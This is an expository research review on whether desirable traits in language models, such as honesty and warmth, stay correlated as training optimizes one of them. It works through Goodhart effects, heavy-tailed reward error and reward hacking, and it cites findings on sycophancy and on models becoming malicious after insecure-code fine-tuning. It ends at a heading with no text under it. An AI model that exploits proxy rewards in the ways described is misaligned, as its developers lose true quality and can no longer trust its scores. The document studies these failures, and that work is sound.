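# Do desirable traits in language models stay correlated under optimization?

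## Which traits, which correlations and what counts as optimization pressure

In research on language models, a trait is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as honesty, harmlessness, warmth or brevity. Desirable traits are often correlated, so a model that scores well on one tends to score well on several others. Developers rely on this correlation because they can reward only part of what they want from a model. In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often check an answer. Sun and van der Schaar note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) that helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to check with such rules, so developers have to learn a reward for them from human data.

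The question is whether traits that go together still do so once training optimizes one of them, or a reward that stands in for it, much harder than before. If they do, a developer who rewards a few measurable traits will improve others as well. Otherwise, the score may rise while a trait that nobody measured gets worse. Developers already train models' character, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, writes that the field does not yet know the core trade-offs of doing so.

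### Helpful, honest, harmless and a few more

Much of the discussion starts from three traits: helpful, honest and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed them as a short definition of an aligned AI system in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, and asks for any missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses appropriate uncertainty and does not claim abilities it lacks. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues chose the three words because they are simple and memorable, and did not expect the traits to be compatible in every case. When a user asks for help with something harmful, helping the user conflicts with avoiding harm to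 others, and they wrote that the best behaviour will involve a compromise.

Three narrower traits also matter. Brevity is the tendency to give short answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the claims that a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are true. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes warmth as interpersonal engagement and tone. Lambert illustrates warmth with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply advises the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the warmer one acknowledges the stress before giving much the same advice.

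Some of these traits overlap by definition. Askell and colleagues placed concision under helpfulness and calibration under honesty, so a judge who follows their scheme will credit a short answer with some helpfulness, and that alone will make the two traits correlate. Tests can overlap as well. The same team wrote roughly fifty test comparisons for each of the three main traits, and their models did best on honesty, even though they readily made things up in conversation. The team suspected that the honesty questions tracked general capability more closely than the others because they partly measured accuracy. Two traits can therefore rise together across models merely because more capable models do better on both tests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports some improvement in honesty but describes its work on the trait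 as only scratching the surface.

### How training applies pressure

Language models acquire their traits in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by stray facts and leftover web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

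Post-training is the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and it mostly uses three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each of them a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a program that checks an answer or from a reward model, a separate model that has learned from human comparisons which responses people prefer. Training therefore raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the developers want.

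*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for one open family of models. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, ran two much smaller stages to strengthen particular skills and the handling of long documents, and then applied SFT, DPO and RL. For the largest model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. For one version, the team chose DPO pairs to encourage concise responses, and they report that RL then improved performance while keeping the responses brief.

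To say how hard training has pushed, researchers need a measure of how much a model has changed. A model assigns a probability to every possible response, and training shifts those probabilities. KL divergence measures the shift:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to a response $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the starting model's probability for the same response. The sum is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose a model has only two possible replies and starts out giving each half the time. If training moves the split to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. With the two models swapped, it is about 0.51. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so the common phrase "KL distance" is loose usage, as Lambert notes.

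Optimization pressure means how far training or selection moves a model toward a target, and it is commonly measured by KL divergence. Many RL set-ups subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, so a developer can raise the pressure by shrinking the penalty or training for longer. A developer can also apply pressure without training, by sampling many responses and keeping only the one with the highest score. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its content, so two runs could end at the same value even if one made the model briefer and the other made it ruder.

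Post-training can also cost a model some of its general ability, a loss known as the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

In this formula $\Phi$ is the result on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A positive value means the result got worse, and a negative value means it improved, which Askell and colleagues called an alignment bonus. The definition doesn't specify the cause of a loss. Safety training may interfere with what the model learned earlier, but poorly chosen data or badly tuned refusals can also lower the score. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as an ability. Sun and colleagues include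 truthfulness among the general abilities that safety training can damage, which makes a drop in truthful answers an alignment tax. The helpful, honest and harmless scheme treats honesty as part of alignment, so the same drop is a conflict between two desirable traits.

### Four things that people call correlation

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two scores rise and fall together around their averages. To compute one, a researcher needs scores on both traits for each case. In work on language models, the cases may be different models, checkpoints of one model or responses from one model, and a correlation found across one kind of case need not hold across another. People sometimes call traits correlated when they also mean that one affects the other, which a correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

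Comparisons across models have found quite different correlations between traits. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with a mean of 0.54. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.01) between truthfulness and strictness in refusing across 134 models. Such results help someone choose among finished models, but they are much less informative about training, because the models differ in size, data and developer, and any of these may affect both traits.

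Measuring a correlation across checkpoints, the saved copies of one model at successive points in its training, removes the differences between developers. But any two traits that both increase during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Researchers can also hold the model fixed and compare its responses. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each pair of prompt and response a trait score and define the model's trait level as the average score, weighted by how likely each pair is. A model's warmer answers may also be longer or more flattering. RL makes some answers more likely than others, so the correlation across responses bears directly on which other traits will change when one is rewarded.

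To find a causal effect, a researcher deliberately raises one trait and measures the change in another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, and call the change in an untargeted trait spillover. Unlike correlation, which is symmetric, spillover has a direction. Training for warmth may change honesty even if training for honesty doesn't change warmth. In their SFT experiments, the effect of training one trait on a second was only weakly related to the effect of training the second on the first (rank correlation 0.18). Some effects were also counterintuitive. For example, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests.

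Two behaviours can be causally linked even when no correlation between them is visible. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning was intended to link two behaviours. It left both at or near zero, so there was almost nothing to correlate in the model's responses. Fine-tuning on one behaviour then raised both. Without the first round, the same fine-tuning raised only the behaviour it targeted.

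An invented example shows how different kinds of correlation can conflict. Three developers each train a model with a reward for warmth and score it for warmth and honesty, from 0 to 100, at three points during training.

| Model | Start of the run | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | warmth 30, honesty 50 | warmth 40, honesty 46 | warmth 50, honesty 42 |
| B | warmth 45, honesty 65 | warmth 55, honesty 61 | warmth 65, honesty 57 |
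| C | warmth 60, honesty 80 | warmth 70, honesty 76 | warmth 80, honesty 72 |

Within each column, warmer models are more honest, and the correlation across the three finished models is exactly 1. But honesty falls as warmth rises along each row, giving a correlation of exactly −1 within each run. These patterns could both arise if the developer of model C had better data, which improved both traits, while every model became a little less honest each time training rewarded it for sounding warmer. Pooling all nine checkpoints gives a correlation of about 0.66, which hides the loss of honesty within each run.

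Statisticians call this kind of disagreement Simpson's paradox, and it also arises in psychology when researchers compare people. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, repeat a hypothetical example in which coffee makes every drinker more neurotic, although people who drink more coffee are less neurotic than others. Naefgen and Gaschler (2022), in *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, give the example that good typists are both fast and accurate, yet any one typist may make more errors when hurrying. They interpret a negative correlation within a person as a sign that two tasks compete for a limited resource, and a positive one as a sign that a common factor helps with both. This interpretation depends on the resource staying roughly fixed during data collection, which may well not be true of training, since a model can gain ability during the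 run.

Real instances also occur in language-model data, though for technical measures rather than character traits. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compared how similarly a model represents two languages with how well a skill carries over from one to the other. The correlation was −0.18 when three models were pooled, but +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within the individual models. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's confidence and the faithfulness of its written reasoning, meaning how far that reasoning determines the answer. The correlation was −0.97 between languages and about zero within each language, so an association between groups can disappear within them without reversing.

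Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of random tables contained a full reversal, so full reversals may be fairly rare in arbitrary data. This is less reassuring for training, because a reward for warmth makes a model warmer, which is exactly the change that would expose any trade-off between warmth and honesty.

### What pressure can do to a correlation

If two traits correlate positively before training and training then puts pressure on one of them, the correlation can persist at about its old size, weaken toward zero, reverse and become negative, or strengthen. For a causal effect, the same four words describe the effect of each further step of training. If warmth training at first adds one point of honesty for every two points of warmth, the effect persists while that rate holds, weakens when the rate drops, reverses when honesty begins to fall, and strengthens when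 the rate rises. Goodhart effects, in which selecting on a measure weakens its relationship to its target, give a general reason to expect weakening and sometimes reversal.

A correlation can weaken while the second trait improves, because the coefficient depends on how scores vary around their averages and not on the averages themselves. Suppose the three invented models had finished with honesty scores of 85, 88 and 86 instead of 42, 57 and 72. The correlation with warmth across models would have dropped from 1 to about 0.33, even though every model had become more honest. With the original scores, the correlation across models is 1 at both the start and the end of the runs, but every model loses eight points of honesty. A developer who cares about honesty therefore needs to know its level as well as its correlation with warmth.

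The limits of a scale can weaken a correlation on their own. Once most models score close to 100 for honesty, little variation remains to correlate with another trait. Hunter and colleagues had a related problem when they tested whether spillover was equal in both directions. Some traits were already near the top or bottom of the scale before training and had room to move only one way. A near-zero effect on such a trait was uninformative, so they left those cases out of the comparison.

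## What statistics predicts when one of two correlated traits is selected

Suppose a developer samples many responses from a model, scores each one on two correlated traits and keeps only those that score highest on one of them. If the scores follow a known joint distribution, we can predict what happens to the other trait. The usual starting point is to assume a pair of normal distributions (bell curves). Under this assumption, raising one trait never lowers the other, so any change in the correlation comes from the selection.

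### Selecting on one trait

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two trait scores, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. If the scores are jointly normal, responses that score $x$ on the first trait average $\rho x$ on the second. With a correlation of 0.8, responses that score two standard deviations above average on $X$ score, on average, 1.6 standard deviations above average on $Y$.

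Now let the developer keep every response with $X$ above a cutoff $c$. Two quantities describe the group that remains:

$$\lambda = \frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad v = 1 + c\lambda - \lambda^2$$

Here $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $c$, and $\Phi(c)$ is the share of responses below $c$. The remaining responses have an average of $\lambda$ on $X$ and a variance (squared standard deviation) of $v$, down from 1. The results for $Y$ follow:

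$$E[Y \mid X>c] = \rho\lambda, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(X,Y \mid X>c) = \frac{\rho\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{\rho^2 v + 1 - \rho^2}}$$

A cutoff of 2 keeps 2.3% of responses and gives $\lambda \approx 2.37$ and $v \approx 0.114$. If the correlation is 0.8 before selection, the kept responses average about 1.9 standard deviations above the original mean on $Y$, but the correlation among them is only about 0.41. The table repeats the calculation for other cutoffs and gives the KL divergence from the original responses, which equals $\ln(1/\alpha)$ when the developer keeps the best fraction $\alpha$.

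| Cutoff on X | Share kept | KL divergence | Average X | Average Y | Correlation in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.84 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.78 | 2.37 | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.61 | 3.28 | 2.63 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 10.36 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 0.28 |

The correlation drops because the cutoff removes most of the variation in $X$, while the part of $Y$ unrelated to $X$ varies as much as before. $Y$ improves in every row, but it falls further behind $X$. The overlap between the best on each trait also shrinks as the cutoff rises. About 43% of the top 2.3% on $X$ are also in the top 2.3% on $Y$, but about 16% of the top 0.003% on $X$ are also in the top 0.003% on $Y$.

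*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary world in which intelligence and conscientiousness are independent and contribute equally to wealth. This world has no hidden trade-offs, even at the extremes, but the smartest people still aren't the richest. An extremely intelligent person can have only ordinary conscientiousness, and will then probably be less rich than someone who is very high on both.

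Unlike a cutoff, a reward with a KL penalty can raise both traits without weakening their correlation. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for a response, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the size of the penalty, the optimal trained distribution is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. When the reward is $X$ and the two traits are jointly normal, this formula shifts their averages without changing their spread or correlation. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average of $X$ rises by 2 and that of $Y$ by 1.6, and the correlation stays at 0.8. The weaker correlation in the table therefore comes from the hard cutoff, and a developer who trains with a KL penalty may not see the correlation weaken even when $Y$ lags behind $X$ by just as much.

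### Selecting on a total

Developers rarely choose on one trait alone. A company that compares candidate models will probably release one that does well overall, which amounts roughly to selecting on a sum of traits. If it keeps the candidates with the highest $X + Y$, the correlation among them is

$$\rho_{\text{kept}} = \frac{(1+\rho)v - (1-\rho)}{(1+\rho)v + (1-\rho)}$$

where $v$ is the same variance factor as before. Suppose the correlation is +0.5 among all candidates and the company keeps the top 2.3%. The formula then gives about −0.49. No candidate became worse on one trait as it became better on the other, and the survivors average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on both.

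For normal scores with equal variances, the sum $X + Y$ and the difference $X - Y$ are independent. Selecting on the sum therefore makes candidates' totals similar without changing how much their two scores differ. Among candidates with similar totals, a higher $X$ goes with a lower $Y$. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. When the initial correlation is stronger, it takes stronger selection to produce this effect. If the correlation among all candidates is 0.8, the same selection leaves a correlation of about 0.01.

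A negative correlation among released models is therefore weak evidence that training traded one trait for another. But the effect only lowers correlations, so it can't explain the mostly positive ones that *Pressure Reveals Character* found across 24 models.

### When the old relationship still holds

Effects of this kind are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, can arise from selection alone.

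Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall from selecting on an imperfect measure. A high score partly reflects what the developer wants and partly reflects error, so selecting high scores also selects error. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this. The lag of $Y$ behind $X$ in the normal-distribution example is one instance.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship observed earlier no longer holds. In one form, people fitted too simple a rule. A straight line may describe the ordinary range well because the true relationship curves very little there, but selection then moves to where the curve matters. In the other form, the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which increases regularly with height only up to the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

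Only extremal Goodhart takes the developer outside the conditions in which the correlation was a good guide. In the normal example, the rule "average $Y$ equals $0.8x$" holds at every value of $x$, however extreme. A developer who knows the correlation can therefore predict the shortfall, and would never predict a fall in average $Y$ as $x$ rises. If honesty drops as a reward for warmth rises, regressional Goodhart with normal scores cannot explain the drop.

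*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example of extremal Goodhart from a traffic simulator. A few self-driving cars among human drivers receive a reward for the average speed of all vehicles, while the designer wants short journeys. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. After training on speed alone, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Motorway traffic then flows freely, which raises the average speed, but drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so no one could have learned from data on human driving that the correlation fails when cars do.

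Training also differs from selection because it changes the model. Manheim and Garrabrant call it causal Goodhart when an intervention changes the relationship between two variables. In their example, students' scores on two tests correlate partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, the remaining differences in scores come from other causes and the two tests correlate less, though the students may be no worse off. In their fourth type, adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends.

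### Why the tails of the error matter

The theoretical work on stronger selection mostly starts from one equation:

$$M = G + \xi$$

$M$ is the measure the developer optimizes, $G$ is the goal, and $\xi$ is the error. For a language model, $M$ could be the score from a reward model and $G$ the true quality of a response. The equation can also describe two traits. If warmth is the measure and honesty is the goal, the error is everything that makes a response warm without making it honest.

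A response with a very high measure $M$ has a high goal value $G$, a high error $\xi$, or both. If $G$ and $\xi$ are normal and independent, the most likely explanation is that both contribute. When the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5625, the correlation between measure and goal is 0.8. Responses with a measure of 4 then have an average goal value of 2.56 and an average error of 1.44. The goal makes up 64% of the measure on average, however high the measure is.

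This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values declines more slowly than any exponential function. Under a normal distribution, a value above 4 standard deviations is about 700 times as rare as one above 2. But if the chance of an error above $x$ is proportional to $1/x^3$, a type of heavy tail called a power law, doubling $x$ makes such an error only eight times as rare, however large $x$ is. If the goal has a lighter tail, an extremely high measure then most likely comes from a very large error and an ordinary goal value.

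*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty doesn't always protect against this. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting model. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the starting model but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high reward.

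If a reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, rewards above 1,000 originally occur once in a billion responses. A trained model that produces them 1% of the time has an average reward more than 10 higher, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average rises by about as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. For a normal reward with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

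If the extreme rewards come from error and the goal has a light tail, the average value of the goal barely moves, because nearly all the responses are ones the starting model would have given. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though "catastrophic" here means only that the optimization achieved nothing. Their result shows that such policies exist, but RL may not find them. They acknowledge that this depends on how training proceeds, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow.

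The result they proved for light tails and an independent error is much more favourable, because the average goal grows without limit as the penalty shrinks toward zero, provided that the goal has no upper bound. This follows from the formula for the best trained distribution. Since the reward is $G + \xi$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into $e^{G/\beta}$ times $e^{\xi/\beta}$. If the goal and the error are independent, training reweights the goal exactly as it would if the reward contained no error, although some of the KL divergence is wasted on reweighting the error.

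Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the reward distributions from two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens were also roughly normal.

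Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. If Llama produced the best sequence 1% of the time, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The same KL divergence would allow a developer to keep only the best response in about 630,000. This is reasonable evidence against an exploit that greatly raises the reward at a low KL divergence in this reward model, though the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Also, a light-tailed reward only suggests that its error is light-tailed.

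### From harmless to harmful

Kwa and colleagues asked how high the goal can go. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examined the correlation between measure and goal within the top fraction of candidates, again with an independent error. If scores are normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero as the fraction shrinks, but extremely slowly if the measure is good. With an initial correlation of 0.99, by their approximation, it fades when about one candidate in fifty billion is selected.

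They also considered a goal that can only lie between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, the average goal rises to a plateau, where its correlation with the measure is zero. With a power-law error, the average goal rises, then falls sharply to where it would have been with no selection. On the way, the correlation inside the top group becomes negative.

The correlation is negative even though the error is independent of the goal. To pass a high cutoff, a candidate that does poorly on the goal needs a larger error than one that does well. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the typical qualifying error exceeds it. So among the candidates that pass, those that do worst on the goal tend to score highest on the measure.

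Their rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction than about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ can be counterproductive. That limit is about half of the candidates for a correlation of 0.9, and about the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is derived for a bounded goal with a power-law error, and the normal case shows how much it depends on those assumptions. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the result reverses, and the correlation inside the top group approaches 1.

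*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible outcomes into four cases by what happens as the cutoff on the measure rises toward its limit.

| Case | Correlation among those above the cutoff | Average goal among those above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
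| Weak | any | stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | any | falls to its minimum |

The normal-distribution example at the start of this section counts as benign, since $Y$ rises without limit while its correlation with $X$ fades. Catastrophic Goodhart counts as weak, because the goal ends at its ordinary average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so their bounded goal with a power-law error was classed as strong. In the later scheme it is weak, because the average goal returns to where it began instead of falling to its minimum.

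### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. For a reward model, this would mean that its mistakes are as frequent and as large for truthful answers as for false ones. This seems unlikely, because a confident tone or a compliment might raise the score of a false answer much more than that of a true one, which already scores well on its merits.

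The evidence also counts against independence. In experiments, hard optimization against a learned reward model has eventually lowered true quality. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't cause this decline, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to be light-tailed. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are dependent, so that the responses a reward model overrates most are also bad.

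Dependence does little harm if everything is normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the goal and the error have variances $a$ and $b$ and a covariance $c$, which is positive when they tend to rise together. As the cutoff $m$ on the measure rises, the average goal approaches

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The numerator $a + c$ is also the covariance between the measure and the goal before any selection. If the variables are jointly normal and this covariance is positive, the goal rises without limit as selection strengthens, so optimization never makes a helpful measure harmful.

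The guarantee fails outside that case, even with light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal with a standard normal distribution and a measure that is perfectly accurate except when the goal is within one standard deviation of its average, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of the goal. A very high measure can come from an equally high goal, but it comes far more often from a mediocre goal with a large error, so hard selection picks mediocre goals. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average goal as zero. The limit is actually one standard deviation above average, the upper edge of the noisy band, but they are right that the goal stops improving. If the error had been equally large at every level of the goal, selection would have raised the goal without limit, so making the measure more accurate for the best responses made the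 outcome worse.

When errors are heavy-tailed, stronger selection can lower the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, so the average goal falls toward its minimum of zero as the cutoff rises. In one version, each doubling of the cutoff divides the average goal by four. With a somewhat lighter tail it falls even faster, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the goal has no minimum and falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

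El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants, using a measure that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8, the same as in the normal example. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have scored 56,539. Selecting on a measure can therefore give a poor result even when its correlation with the goal is 0.8. They chose the set-up to show that such a failure is possible, so it doesn't indicate how often one occurs.

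Laidlaw and colleagues worked out exactly how much it does promise. They define reward hacking as the situation in which a measure correlates with the goal under the starting model, but optimizing the measure makes the goal worse than it was at the start. Their guarantee holds for any form of dependence:

$$\frac{\Delta G}{\sigma_G} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta M}{\sigma_M} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

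Here $\Delta G$ and $\Delta M$ are the changes in the average goal and measure, $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations of the goal and measure under the starting model, and $r$ is their correlation under that model. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, like KL divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the sum of $P(y)^2/Q(y)$ over all responses, minus 1, so it grows much faster than KL divergence when the trained model favours responses that the starting model almost never gave.

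If a normally distributed measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, and a developer keeps the half of the responses that score highest on the measure, the goal must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the developer keeps only the top 10%, a rise is no longer guaranteed. At the top 2.3%, the formula allows the goal to fall by almost two standard deviations, whereas joint normality predicts a rise of 1.9. The two results differ only because of the assumptions made about the rest of the distribution.

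Given this formula, one remedy is to penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. The heavy-tailed exploit with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with a language model, using a small reward model as the measure and a larger one as a stand-in for the goal. The starting model scored 16.37 on the goal, and optimization without any penalty reduced this to 9.16. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and their best scores were close, at 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared.

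### Traits left out of the reward

A reward can also fail because it omits a trait. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, all drawing on the same limited resource. The reward covers only some of these attributes, so an optimizer can always increase its reward by taking resources from one that is omitted.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People value the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of about 17.6. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement. As these rise, the total improves until all four attributes equal 5 and the total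 is 20. Further optimization then lowers the total. When diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the total is about 14.1, below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the total becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The result holds for any optimizer and any choice of omitted attributes.

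The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute uses some of a shared resource. Once that resource is exhausted, no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some traits of language models do compete in this way. For example, a 100-word answer has limited room for warnings, detail and sympathy. It is less clear that honesty and warmth draw on a common resource, and a language model that becomes more capable during training may improve on both. The resource model is best read as describing traits near the Pareto frontier, where no trait can improve without a loss in another.

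Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to prevent the optimizer from changing the attributes that the reward omits, which is difficult when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the reward at regular intervals so that it covers whatever people would currently gain most from improving. If the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between revisions, each step improves the total. In the example, the designer would have needed to revise the reward around the point where all four attributes equalled 5.

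### When extremes stay together

Kirchner (2026), in *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, argues that correlated traits need not separate, even under strong selection pressure. The paper's first example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who reached the top in bodybuilding, film, politics and property. Kirchner supposes that about 100,000 of the world's eight billion people are at the top of some field. If success in each field were independent, the expected number of people at the top of four fields would be about one in a hundred billion, but Kirchner counts four or five such people.

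The count is loose, since Kirchner picked the people and fields after the fact and describes the calculation as a foil rather than an estimate. Kirchner uses it to motivate two mechanisms that can make extremes in different traits occur together. One is a common cause that contributes to several traits. The other is a cascade, in which success in one field helps bring about success in the next. For example, Schwarzenegger's physique and fame led to film roles, and film stardom later helped him in an election.

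A common cause doesn't by itself keep two traits together at the extremes. The normal pair with a correlation of 0.8 can arise from a common cause plus separate influences on each trait, yet the overlap between the top scorers on each trait shrank from 43% to 16% as selection became stricter. The outcome depends on whether the common cause has a heavier tail than the separate influences, as Kirchner partly notes in a footnote. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each the sum of a shared power-law factor and a small normal influence of their own. An extreme value of $X$ then almost certainly comes from the shared factor, which makes $Y$ extreme as well, so the overlap would approach 100%. The same mathematics makes heavy-tailed errors dangerous, but here the heavy tail is in the factor the traits share.

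In a language model, the common cause might be a persona, a coherent character that links many traits. Kirchner cites several findings that traits shift together in training. In one, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations, so these links can spread bad traits as well as good ones. If rewarding helpfulness strengthens a generally decent character, honesty should rise too, but if it strengthens an eager-to-please one, sycophancy may rise instead. Kirchner considers it an open empirical question which description fits AI training.

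### What theory leaves to measurement

The theorems start from a joint distribution of traits and errors, which nobody knows for a real model. We can estimate only the middle of that distribution by sampling responses. Out of 1,000 responses, about 23 will be more than two standard deviations above average on a normally distributed trait. A KL divergence of about 10 corresponds to keeping the best response in 32,000, so the sample probably contains no response that extreme. A normal pair of traits and a pair with a heavy-tailed common cause could both have a correlation of 0.8 in such a sample, but the theory predicts opposite behavior at their extremes.

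Test scores with a fixed range, such as honesty from 0 to 100, can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Neither can the scores from a reward model that accepts only texts of limited length. Kwa and colleagues still treat such a distribution as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. We can only tell from data whether it meets these conditions over the range that training covers.

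In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from this ignorance that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization. The claim about the default goes beyond the theorems, which give the outcome for each kind of error but not the probability of each kind. The claim about the breaking point is better supported, since a correlation measured before training is compatible with almost any later result.

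A developer who can't predict the breaking point can still detect it during training. Kirchner suggests tracking how likely a model is to accept correction, given that it is extremely helpful, and checking whether this probability holds, decays or reverses as optimization pressure increases. Developers can do the same for any pair of traits, but they must score the second trait with a test that the reward doesn't use. Otherwise, the errors that raised the reward may also raise the test score.

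## How reinforcement learning changes traits it does not reward

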